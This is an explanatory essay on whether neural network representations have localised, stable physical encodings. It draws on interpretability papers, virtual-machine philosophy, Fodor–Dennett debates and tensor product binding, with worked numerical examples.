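# Whether neural network representations have stable, localised physical encodings, and what this means for probing

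## What it means for a representation to have a physical encoding

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, so nobody chooses where in the network any particular piece of information will be. Much interpretability research therefore involves searching a trained network for the place that holds a concept, a fact, a board position or a goal, so that researchers can read or change it. It is not obvious that such a place has to exist, and whether it does depends largely on what counts as a place.

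A *neuron* holds one number, its activation. It gets that number by taking a weighted sum of the activations that feed into it and, usually, passing the sum through a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The *weights* are the multipliers in those sums; they stay fixed once training ends. A *layer* is a group of neurons that compute side by side from the same inputs. The list of a layer's activations for one input is an *activation vector*, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A *direction* in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, and the position of an activation vector along it is a single number, just as a neuron's activation is. (A neuron is itself a direction: weight 1 on one axis, 0 on the rest.)

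Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a *residual stream*, described by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model carries a running vector, and every layer reads from that vector through its weights and adds its own result back in. The stream is the sum of everything written to it so far and does no computing of its own.

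A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. A linear probe does this by measuring the activations' position along one direction. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. Researchers commonly use probes to find out what information can be recovered from a network's activations, and interventions to test what the rest of the network responds to.

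### Content and vehicle

The word "representation" slides between two things. The post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, separates them with a standard distinction. The *content* is what the network represents, some property of the input such as having fur. The *vehicle* is whatever inside the network carries that content: the activation of a unit, say, or a region of activation space. On a map, the ink is the vehicle and the territory is the content. Interpretability papers blur the two in the word "feature", which the same authors use now for a dog's snout in the picture and now for the neuron that responds to it. The safer usage keeps "feature" for the property. The *physical encoding* of a piece of information is then its vehicle, the state of the activations or weights that carries it. ("Physical" is modest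 here. It means the numbers in the network, not the transistors that hold them.)

Activations can carry information about a property without representing it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation: the activations bear information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the activations can in principle get the property wrong. The third criterion matters for explaining errors. Harding imagines the language model BERT, tuned to judge grammar, rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher who suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. A probe can provide evidence about the first criterion, but testing the second requires intervening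 on the activations.

The debate over what representational vehicles look like predates deep learning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted *local* codes, which use one unit for each entity, with *distributed* codes, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. In neuroscience, the local view was known as the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) traces how neuroscientists shifted their attention from single neurons to populations, and how interpretability researchers are now doing the same. Hinton and colleagues argued that a pattern exists nowhere while it is inactive. The network re-creates it from connection strengths, and because each connection helps to store many patterns, one cannot point to the place where a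 given memory is. They also thought that different modules handle different kinds of thing, and that codes are distributed within each module. Any claim about location therefore has to specify its scale, since such codes are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Recoverable, localised, unique, stable

When someone reports having found where a network represents colour, the report may contain any of four claims.

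- The information is recoverable: some reader, such as a probe, can get it out of the network's state.
- It is localised: it is confined to an identifiable part, such as a neuron, a direction, a layer or a set of weights.
- Its location is unique: no other part carries it as well.
- It is stable: the encoding stays the same when something else varies, such as the input or the training run.

Probing experiments establish the first. The other three do not follow from it, and a small case is enough to break each inference.

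Take localisation to a neuron. Suppose colour is +1 or −1, and each of a thousand neurons holds one tenth of that value plus independent random noise of standard deviation 1. A single neuron gives the right colour 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin. The average of all thousand gives it 99.9% of the time. Delete any hundred neurons and the figure still rounds to 99.9%. A probe would report near-perfect recovery, and yet no neuron and no small group of neurons holds the colour. (A direction does, since an average is a weighted combination.)

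An encoding in a transformer need not be unique. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream persists until a later layer removes it. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, can also copy it from one token's stream into another's. If layer 5 writes the colour, probes may well find it at layers 6, 7 and 8 too, so a probe's success at layer 7 is no evidence that layer 7 has the only copy.

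Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of an unstable representation in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They fitted a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. The fitting data included prompts announcing an "opposite day", so that the direction would not simply track whichever answer the model was about to give. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model. The direction still separated factual from non-factual answers to basic science questions, but the scores reversed for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", with answers labelled factual now scoring as non-factual. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about qualia, which is presumably why the team also used a conversation about chakras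 in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The same reversal appeared there. By the end of either conversation, a probe fitted at the start would have labelled the relevant answers the wrong way round.

### A colour neuron that comes and goes

The gap between "recoverable" and "localised" shows most cleanly in an example with two neurons. Let colour $c$ and shape $s$ each take the value +1 or −1. Network A has one neuron for each, so its activation vector is $a = (c, s)$. Network B holds

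$$b = \left(\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{c-s}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

This is $b = Ra$ for a matrix $R$ that preserves all lengths and angles. (Strictly, this $R$ turns the axes by 45 degrees and also flips one of them. The literature tends to say "rotation" for both, and nothing below depends on the flip.)

If A's next layer multiplies by weights $W$ and B's multiplies by $WR^{T}$, then B computes $WR^{T}Ra = Wa$, the same as A, because $R^{T}R$ is the identity. The two networks therefore produce the same output for every input.

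Linear probes also give the same result for A and B. In A, the colour probe puts weight 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the second. In B, it puts $1/\sqrt{2}$ on each, so the weighted sum is $(c+s+c-s)/2 = c$. Both probes recover colour perfectly, and the usual penalty on large probe weights, the sum of their squares, is the same for both.

But only A has a colour neuron. B's first neuron is positive when colour and shape are both +1, negative when both are −1, and zero when they differ. It therefore determines the colour for half the inputs, and guessing on the other half gives 75% accuracy overall, the same as for shape. Setting A's first neuron to zero removes the colour and leaves the shape unchanged. If B's first neuron is set to zero, the next layer receives $(c-s)/2$ in place of the colour and $(s-c)/2$ in place of the shape. These equal the original values when colour and shape differ,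 but are both zero when they agree. Removing colour alone from B requires removing the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$.

Colour is localised to a direction in both networks but to a neuron only in A. The two networks produce the same outputs, and a linear probe is equally accurate on both. A researcher who reports that A "has a colour neuron" is therefore correct, but whether colour is localised to a neuron doesn't affect what A computes.

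### When the neuron axes matter

That last remark holds because the layer in the example is linear. Applying ReLU to each neuron's output before the next layer receives it would remove that linearity.

| Colour, shape | A | A after ReLU | B | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) |
| +1, −1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | (0, √2) |
| −1, +1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −√2) | (0, 0) |
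| −1, −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−√2, 0) | (0, 0) |

A still distinguishes all four inputs, but B gives the two with colour −1 the same representation, so no choice of later weights can recover their shape. ReLU acts on each axis separately, so its effect depends on what lies along the axes. A rotation doesn't change what the network computes if the next step is linear and can absorb the inverse, but it generally does if an elementwise nonlinearity comes between the rotation and its inverse.

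Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which invertible matrices $M$ can be applied before a nonlinearity $\sigma$ and then undone by later weights. This requires another invertible matrix $N$ with $\sigma(Mx) = N\sigma(x)$ for every $x$. With no nonlinearity, any invertible $M$ works. With ReLU, $M$ can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, $M$ can only reorder them. They also transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random reorderings and rescalings reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did.

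This gives the neuron axes a special status in some layers, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a *privileged basis*. Whether training uses that status is an empirical question. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained on scenes, with a large catalogue of labelled visual concepts. A unit matched a concept if its strongest activations overlapped the labelled regions well enough. They then rotated the layer's activations at random and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. As with networks A and B, a next layer that undid the rotation would have given identical outputs, so the drop reflects only how concepts line up with the axes. The count misses units that track something unlabelled, but this is true both before and after the rotation.

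Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on networks with and without the nonlinearity. Rotation lowered the number of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, another image network. It did not lower the number in a version without the ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks, and it raised the number in a third network that also lacks a nonlinearity at that point. These results fit the theory, but the networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units to begin with, so their counts had less room to fall.

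Even with a privileged basis, the neuron isn't necessarily the right unit of analysis. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that they often don't, partly because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Local vs distributed representations* compared neurons with other directions by asking 560 people to judge which of two images shared a visual pattern with a set of examples. They did better when the examples came from directions that an algorithm had extracted from a ResNet-50 than when they came from its single neurons. This is consistent with the AlexNet result that random directions are worse than neurons, since well-chosen directions can still be better.

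The residual stream should be the opposite case. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it does not change what the model computes. The architecture therefore does not determine which rotation a training run ends up with. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that separately trained copies of a small transformer differ by what looks like a random rotation, and that fitting one matrix per pair of copies removes most of the difference. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest models have about 70 million parameters.

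In practice, the axes of the stream are not quite arbitrary either. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a transformer with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. This should not happen if every feature points in a random direction, because each would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. Yet the model does not need these special axes. When they rotated a trained model of this kind, after swapping its normalisation step for one that ignores the choice of axes, the loss barely changed. Models trained with random rotations built into the stream also did as well as the original. They tentatively attribute the special axes to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from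 other directions. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate the parameters, train, and rotate back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one.

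## How a program can contain structures with no physical part of their own

In network B, colour had a direction but no neuron of its own. Ordinary software provides a more extreme example, because some of the objects that people read, edit and rely on every day have no part of the machine to themselves.

A window in a word processor is a mild example, because it is distinct from the pattern of light that displays it. Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, points out that the window stays open when you switch the monitor off. If you plug in a second monitor, there are two patterns but still one window. The text has no fixed location either. It is in working memory while you type, saving it puts a copy on the disk as well, and closing the window leaves only the disk copy.

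Programmers describe such structures as parts of a *virtual machine*. Poplog's *How a programming language is specified*, a primer for the language Pop-11, explains the term as the set of objects a language provides, such as lists, numbers and arrays, together with the actions a program can perform on them. Sloman (2007), in *Supervenience, Implementation and Virtual Machines*, distinguishes the program, which is a static piece of text, from the *running* virtual machine, which exists when a computer executes that text and in which things happen. A running chess program contains pawns, threats and captures, although no transistor is a pawn. The running machine is more than a way of looking at the transistors, because it makes definite claims about what would have happened otherwise true, such as the claim that one piece would have been captured if a particular pawn had moved.

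Even when a virtual object has a location, that location may change. While the chess program runs, its garbage collector (a routine that reclaims unused memory) may move the stored board to new addresses without affecting the game.

"Virtual" is an unfortunate word here because it suggests something imaginary. Sloman (2009), in *Virtual Machines and the Metaphysics of Science*, disagrees with Daniel Dennett's remark that talk of virtual machines is, officially, just metaphor. If an engineer reports that a program failed because it never checked some condition, Sloman takes the report as literally true and distinct from a diagnosis of a broken component.

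### Four ordinary cases

Suppose a program needs a table with a million rows and a million columns, which makes $10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{12}$ cells. At 8 bytes per cell, storing all of it would take 8 terabytes. If nearly every cell contains zero, a programmer will use a *sparse array* instead, which stores only the exceptions. Here there are three:

| Row | Column | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
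| 40,000 | 12 | −1 |
| 999,999 | 3 | 8 |

The list holds three entries, each with a row, a column and a value, so at 8 bytes per number it takes up 72 bytes. Given a row and a column, a short piece of lookup code searches the list and returns the value if it finds an entry, or 0 if it doesn't. A program gets 5 when it reads cell (2, 7) and 0 when it reads cell (500, 500). It could read all $10^{12}$ cells in turn and get a number each time, even though 999,999,999,997 of them have no memory location.

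If the program now writes 9 to cell (500, 500), the code finds no entry to overwrite, so it adds a fourth row to the list, giving the cell a location it did not have before. Writing 0 there again may delete the row, depending on how the code is written. The program can write to any cell this way, but not to all of them at once, because memory is limited. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for about 670 million entries of 24 bytes each, less than 0.1% of the table. Sloman mentions that memory limits can prevent a virtual machine from doing some things it should in principle be able to do, and also that a sparse array may have more items than the computer has electrons.

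Two programs can also have separate virtual memories that share the same physical blocks. When a running program duplicates itself, the duplicate should start with its own copy of everything in the original's memory. Suppose that is one gigabyte, which the operating system manages as 262,144 blocks of 4 kilobytes. Copying them all would be slow and often pointless, so the system uses a technique called *copy-on-write*. It gives both programs references to the same blocks and makes them read-only. Each program can still read the right contents. When one of them tries to change a byte, the hardware interrupts it, and the system copies that single block, redirects the program to the new copy and lets the change go through. The other program still reads the old value, and the two virtual gigabytes now occupy 262,145 blocks. Before the first write, the shared block is no more one program's copy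 than the other's. Afterwards, whose copy it is depends on which program wrote first, because that program moves to the new block and the other keeps the original.

Sharing works differently in an example from Sloman. In a language such as Lisp, the lists (1, 3, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 4, 5) can share a single stored tail, (3, 4, 5). If a program overwrites the 4 through the first list, the second list changes too, so a program can detect the sharing by writing. Copy-on-write hides the sharing from interventions that follow the virtual machine's rules, such as a program's normal writes, but not from interventions that bypass them. If an engineer bypassed the operating system and flipped a bit in the shared block, both programs would read the altered value.

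A program can also put off computing a value until something needs it, which is called *lazy evaluation*. In the language Haskell, one can define the list of all square numbers, and other code can then take the thousandth item and get 1,000,000. The list is infinite, so no memory could hold all of it. The computer stores a recipe for producing items, plus any items it has produced so far. The first read of an item runs the recipe, and the system normally keeps the result for later reads. Reading an item can therefore create a location for it, which took a write in the sparse array. Haskell does not let a program overwrite an item, but a spreadsheet that recalculates on demand does allow overwriting. Typing a new number into an input cell changes what the formula will return next time, and typing a number over the formula replaces the recipe with a stored value.

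Finally, a *compiler* translates a programmer's source text into machine instructions. An optimising compiler may reorganise a calculation in any way that keeps the output the same. Suppose the source text sets `width` to 6 and `height` to 7, multiplies them to get an area, and adds the area to a number that the user types in. The compiler can do the multiplication in advance and emit one instruction, "add 42 to the input". The running program then has no location for `width` and never computes with it, although its output is what the source text specifies. A programmer who pauses the program and tries to inspect `width` will typically get a message that it has been "optimized out". The programmer can't overwrite `width` in the running program either, so changing it to 8 means editing the source text and compiling again, after which the instruction adds 56.

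It is doubtful whether `width` is still a virtual structure at all. A program can read an unstored cell of the sparse array because the lookup code is there and running. Nothing in the compiled program can read `width`. The variable survives only in the source text, which is exactly what one should not confuse with a running virtual machine. (If the source let the user alter the width while the program ran, the compiler would have to keep it somewhere, perhaps in a register that holds other variables at other moments.)

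### Shared basis, not missing basis

The information in the sparse array still depends on the hardware, in a way that philosophers call *supervenience*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* says that one class of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. Sloman (1998), in *Supervenience and Implementation*, links this idea to what engineers mean when they speak of implementing one machine in another. He later argues for the link on the grounds that if the state of the physical machine suffices for the state of the virtual one, the virtual state cannot change while the physical state stays the same.

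The sparse array passes this test. When cell (500, 500) changes from 0 to 9, a new row appears in memory. Before the write, the cell's value was 0 because the list had no row for it and the lookup code had a default of 0. Changing that default to 1 would change all 999,999,999,997 unstored cells in the original table at once. The unstored cells therefore do have a physical encoding, but they share it, and none of them has a physical part that carries only its own value.

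The most defensible reading of the position that Sloman developed with Ron Chrisley, notably in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness* (2003), is also that a system can have distinct functional subsystems without separable physical ones to match. Sloman rejects the requirements that each component of a virtual machine correspond to a fixed physical component and that the virtual and physical machines divide into parts in the same way. In the 2009 slides he adds that no part of the physical machine need have the same structure as the virtual machine. However, if some part of a virtual machine can be in any of $N$ states, the physical machine normally needs at least $N$ states too, which is why the sparse array runs out of memory when too many cells become nonzero.

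Sloman credits Matthias Scheutz with a procedure for showing that a physical machine implements a particular virtual one. It starts from a mathematical description of the physical machine, removes detail, and shows that what remains has the structure of the virtual machine. For the sparse array, one would start from the stored rows and the lookup code, and end with a function that takes a row and a column and returns a value. Reads and writes in the physical machine would match reads and writes in the virtual array, without any pairing of array cells with memory addresses. Sloman thinks this works for virtual machines with a formal definition, such as chess, but not for minds or organisms, whose concepts get part of their meaning from causal links to the wider world. *Virtual Machines* (Scheutz, 2014) proposes a framework for relating two machines through their interacting functional units,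 without having to reduce the vocabulary of one to that of the other.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a virtual object is. *What am I?* (Pollock, 2007) dismisses the idea that files are made of some ghostly stuff, and compares them instead to a statue made from a lump of clay. Squashing the clay destroys the statue but not the lump. The comparison suits a saved file better than it suits cell (500, 500) before the write, because the cell has nothing of its own that corresponds to the clay.

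All of this runs from a known program to the hardware. Running it backwards is much harder. Someone who found the three rows of the sparse array in a memory dump, without the lookup code, could not tell whether the default was 0 or 1. They could not even tell that the rows belonged to a table, since they might equally record three payments between numbered accounts. (Some philosophers argue that under a loose enough mapping any physical system implements any computation, but one doesn't need to go that far to have a problem here.)

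Sloman and Chrisley's warning about physical traces is of this kind. Sloman notes that opening up a system may not reveal its virtual machine, because working back from the physical processes can be too hard and measuring them may disrupt the system. Watching the outputs may not help either, since different virtual machines can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and some subsystems may not influence the output for long stretches. He thinks there is a fact about which virtual machine is running, but warns that it can be very difficult to establish for anyone who did not design the system.

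Sloman concludes that neuroscientists searching for the neural correlates of mental events should look for implementations instead. His advice to ask how a state is produced and used, and not just what it correlates with, seems right. But his examples show only that a virtual entity *need not* have a fixed physical correlate. Many program variables keep the same memory address, so researchers have to find out case by case whether a given structure in a given system has a fixed correlate.

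### Does computation need explicit representations?

An older dispute about minds involves something similar to the unstored zeros. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that mental processes are computations and that a computation needs something to compute over, a view summed up in the slogan "no computation without representation". For example, a system that chooses between two actions by computing has to represent the actions and their likely results, and then compare them.

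Dennett replied in a 1977 review of Fodor's book with an example about a chess program. He recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was useful because an opponent who heard it would know to expect a queen that could be chased around the board. Yet Dennett observed that nothing in the program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

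He did not describe the code, but a simple scoring rule could produce this. Suppose a program scores positions partly by counting the moves available to each of its pieces, and both sides have opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares. White's queen has 4 available moves from its starting square and would have 13 from h5. Moving the king's knight to its usual square increases the knight's moves only from 3 to 5, and blocks most of the queen's moves. The rule therefore favours bringing the queen out, although it doesn't mention queens or openings. The preference comes from the rule together with the geometry of the chessboard. A programmer could still change the preference, for instance by giving queen moves less weight in the score, but that would also alter how the program plays in the middle of the game.

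In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Dennett distinguishes three ways a system can represent something. It represents something *explicitly* if a structured object in a functionally relevant place stands for it and some mechanism reads that object. It represents something *implicitly* if the content follows logically from what it represents explicitly. It represents something *tacitly* if it has the know-how but contains nothing that stands for what it knows. The square numbers that a lazy program has yet to compute are close to being represented implicitly, while the chess program's tendency to move its queen early is tacit.

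He also argued that some tacit representation is unavoidable. A rule written down inside a machine does nothing until some mechanism reads and applies it. If that mechanism needed a second written rule for applying the first, it would need a third for applying the second, and so on. Eventually, some mechanism has to behave correctly without following a written rule. A pocket calculator adds correctly because of how its circuits are wired, and writing the rules of addition inside it would be useless unless something in it could already follow them.

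Fodor accepted much of this. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he agreed that not every rule can be explicit, and that the chess program may never have consulted a rule about its queen. But he maintained that whatever the computation operates on must be explicit, so a chess program that works by examining positions must represent those positions. He and Dennett therefore disagree less about the queen than it first appears. Fodor's claim is about the data and allows for tacit rules, while Dennett resists the general expectation that wherever a system behaves as if it believed something, there will be an inner sentence expressing that belief.

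The sparse array is a fair test of Fodor's narrower claim, because cell (500, 500) is data and nothing in storage explicitly represents its value. When a program reads the cell, however, the lookup code produces an actual 0 and passes it on. Similarly, the thousandth square in the lazy list appears in memory when other code needs it. Both cases meet Fodor's requirement if an explicit value only has to be present when the computation uses it, but they refute the requirement if the value has to be stored beforehand. The compiled program is a more difficult case for his claim, because it behaves as though it had multiplied 6 by 7, yet nothing represents the 6 at any time while it runs. Fodor could fairly answer that the running program doesn't multiply, so his claim doesn't require it to represent the 6.

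### What could carry over to a trained network

A programmer wrote the sparse array's lookup code, so the table's dimensions and default value can be read directly from it. A trained network has no equivalent code to consult. If researchers search a network for a stored goal and find nothing, the goal might be virtual in this section's sense, the search might have missed it, or the network might have no such goal. The software cases show that the first possibility is coherent, but they give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

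Defaults carry over most easily. Besides its weights, a neuron usually has a *bias*, a constant that it adds to its weighted sum. Imagine a network that reads only English and French, with a neuron $a$ that is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron that computes $2 - 5a$ and favours English words when the result is positive. For English text the result is 2, and no neuron had to become active to announce English. The bias supplies the answer, much as the lookup code supplies the zeros. The analogy is imperfect, because the French neuron exists and holds a 0, while an unstored cell has no location at all. Nor does a network create locations when it needs them. The number of neurons is fixed before training starts. (A transformer does add a new set of activation vectors for every token it processes, so its working storage grows with the text, but it grows by the same amount whatever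 the token.)

Transformers also share structure, but without the protection of copy-on-write. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so whatever detects a French word at position 3 also detects one at position 300. In effect, one stored set of weights provides hundreds of virtual detectors. Editing those weights to change what happens at position 3 also changes what happens at position 300, because a standard transformer has no mechanism for making a separate copy first. The Lisp lists with a common tail behave the same way.

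Lazy evaluation is a weaker analogy for neural networks. It partly resembles Hinton and colleagues' account of memory, in which an inactive pattern exists nowhere until the connection strengths re-create it. Similarly, a language model's weights produce a pattern of activations only when the model is run on a prompt. But within a single pass, a standard transformer runs every layer on every input, and a later layer cannot make an earlier one compute an additional value. (Mixture-of-experts models skip some components, but a routing step chooses which ones during the forward pass.) A network may contain information from which a fact could be worked out, yet never work it out. The fact would then be implicit in Dennett's sense, but the network would hold no deferred computation that could produce it on request.

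The variable that the compiler removed is the most troublesome analogy for anyone looking for a location. Take three inputs and the procedure "add the first two, add the last two, then add the results". With $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $t = x_2 + x_3$, the output is

$$y = s + t = x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3.$$

A network could have one neuron for $s$ and another for $t$, or just a single output neuron with weights 1, 2 and 1. Both versions give the same output for every input. A researcher who believed the single-neuron network followed the procedure would predict its behaviour perfectly but never find a neuron that holds $s$. A linear probe on the inputs could still calculate $s$ without error, but the network itself doesn't calculate it. Calling $s$ "optimised out" would be misleading, since that suggests somebody put it in. A compiler starts from source code that names its variables, whereas training on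 input-output examples specifies only the desired outputs, which either network would produce.

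## How one activation vector holds many properties and structures

A transformer's activation vector for a single token may need to hold the word's meaning, its grammatical role, the language of the text and much else. The simplest scheme gives each property its own vector and adds up the ones that apply. Network B used this scheme, with $c(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ for colour and $s(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ for shape.

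Adding vectors ignores order. If a network encoded "the dog bit the man" by adding one vector per word, "the man bit the dog" would get the same total. Adding one vector per property causes the same problem when there are two objects, since a red circle beside a blue square has the same four properties as a blue circle beside a red square. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) recounts how Hinton and his co-authors ran into this with points on a plane. If one group of neurons encodes $x$ and another encodes $y$, showing the network two points leaves it unclear which $x$ belongs to which $y$. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

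### Multiplying items by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to encode which item plays which role in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). Each item, or *filler*, has a vector, and so does each *role* that an item can play, such as "first in the list" or "subject of the sentence". Multiplying every number in the item's vector by every number in the role's vector binds the item to the role and gives a grid of products. Adding the grids for all the items gives the encoding of the whole structure.

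Take two letters, $A = (1,1)$ and $B = (1,-1)$, and two roles, first $= (1,1)$ and second $= (1,-1)$. (Letters and roles can share the same numbers without any harm.) The sequence AB is then

$$A \otimes \text{first} + B \otimes \text{second} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same method gives $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$ for BA, so the matrix now depends on the order of the letters. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "first" and halving the result gives the first letter. For AB this is $(2,2)/2 = (1,1)$, which is A, and for BA it is $(2,-2)/2 = (1,-1)$, which is B. The other letter contributes nothing to the product because the two role vectors are at right angles. The halving is needed because the dot product of each role vector with itself is 2.

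| Sequence | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| AB | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| BA | 2, 0 | 0, −2 |
| BB | 2, 0 | −2, 0 |

No single cell shows whether the first letter is A or B in every case. The top row never changes, the bottom-left cell is 0 for both AB and BA, and the bottom-right cell is 0 for both AA and BB. But the sum of the two bottom cells is 2 whenever the first letter is A and −2 whenever it is B. As in network B, the information is localised to a direction rather than a cell.

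Role vectors at right angles to each other are convenient but not essential. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the general rule that each role vector $r_j$ needs an *unbinding vector* $u_j$ whose dot product is 1 with $r_j$ and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying the matrix by $u_j$ then returns the item in role $j$ exactly. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

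Size is more of a problem. Binding a filler of 64 numbers to a role of 64 numbers produces 4,096 products, while the recurrent networks that Zhang and McCoy studied had hidden states (the activation vectors such networks carry from one token to the next) of only 256 numbers. They therefore add a linear step that squeezes the grid into the space available,

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

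where $\mathrm{vec}$ lays the grid out as a list, and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every input.

### Can a constituent without its own cells cause anything?

Smolensky was answering a challenge from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by proposing that both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, and they doubted that neural networks had such parts.

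In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's answer. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", so the word is there to have effects whenever the sentence is. A tensor product doesn't guarantee that its constituents are present. In the example, the matrix for "A is first" has a 1 in all four cells, but the matrix for AB has zeros in two of them, so a machine that holds the matrix for AB does not hold the one for "A is first" anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents are not really present and therefore can't cause anything, which leaves systematicity unexplained.

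The objection depends on the choice of role vectors, which looks superficial. With $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as the role vectors, AB becomes a matrix with A in the left column and B in the right. Each letter then has its own cells, and the objection no longer applies. Yet the two encodings differ only by an invertible linear map, as do those of networks A and B.

Smolensky replied in a 1995 chapter, conceding part of the point. He said that the activations and connections cause the network's behaviour, but that the constituents are still needed to explain it. In the example, flipping the signs in the right-hand column of the matrix turns AB into BA and BA into AB, and leaves AA and BB unchanged. We can describe that operation completely without mentioning letters, but to explain why it reverses every sequence, we have to say that it exchanges the two role vectors.

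He may have conceded too much. On a widely held view of causation, a variable is a cause if intervening on it would change the outcome. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that one can carve the same system into different sets of variables, and that any one-to-one translation between two sets carries interventions across as well. Setting a single variable in one carving may mean changing several in the other. The four cells translate one-to-one into two numbers for the first item and two for the second. To change the first letter of AB from A to B, add $(B - A) \otimes \text{first}$:

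$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-2&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is the matrix for BB. The intervention altered two cells but changed only the first letter. If later layers read the letters by unbinding, their output will change accordingly, and a constituent can't reasonably be required to have more causal power than that.

Fodor and McLaughlin could fairly reply that this is too easy to achieve, because the matrix for AB is also the sum of $(2,0) \otimes (1,0)$ and $(0,2) \otimes (0,1)$, which involves neither A nor B. Nothing in the matrix itself favours one decomposition over the other. Evidence that a network uses a particular decomposition has to come from how its encodings vary across many inputs and from how later layers respond to them.

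### Filler-role structure in trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for evidence of that kind in networks not designed to use tensor products. They chose the fillers and roles for each input, then fitted the filler vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula matched the network's activation vectors as closely as possible. To test the fit, they replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

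They started with ten recurrent networks that had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the substituted vectors gave the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in every network. When all letters had the same role, which reduces the formula to plain addition, the approximation was poor. Plain addition did approximate networks well when they had learned to sort the letters alphabetically, a task for which input order is irrelevant.

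In a larger test, they used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code and turning sentences into questions. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of each prompt at every layer. When the roles suited the task, the model's average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

They also edited the model's own vectors. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added its vector for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. The model should then respond as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. This answers the objection that the formula could pass the substitution test by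 reproducing whole activation vectors, even if the network did not use the formula's separate parts.

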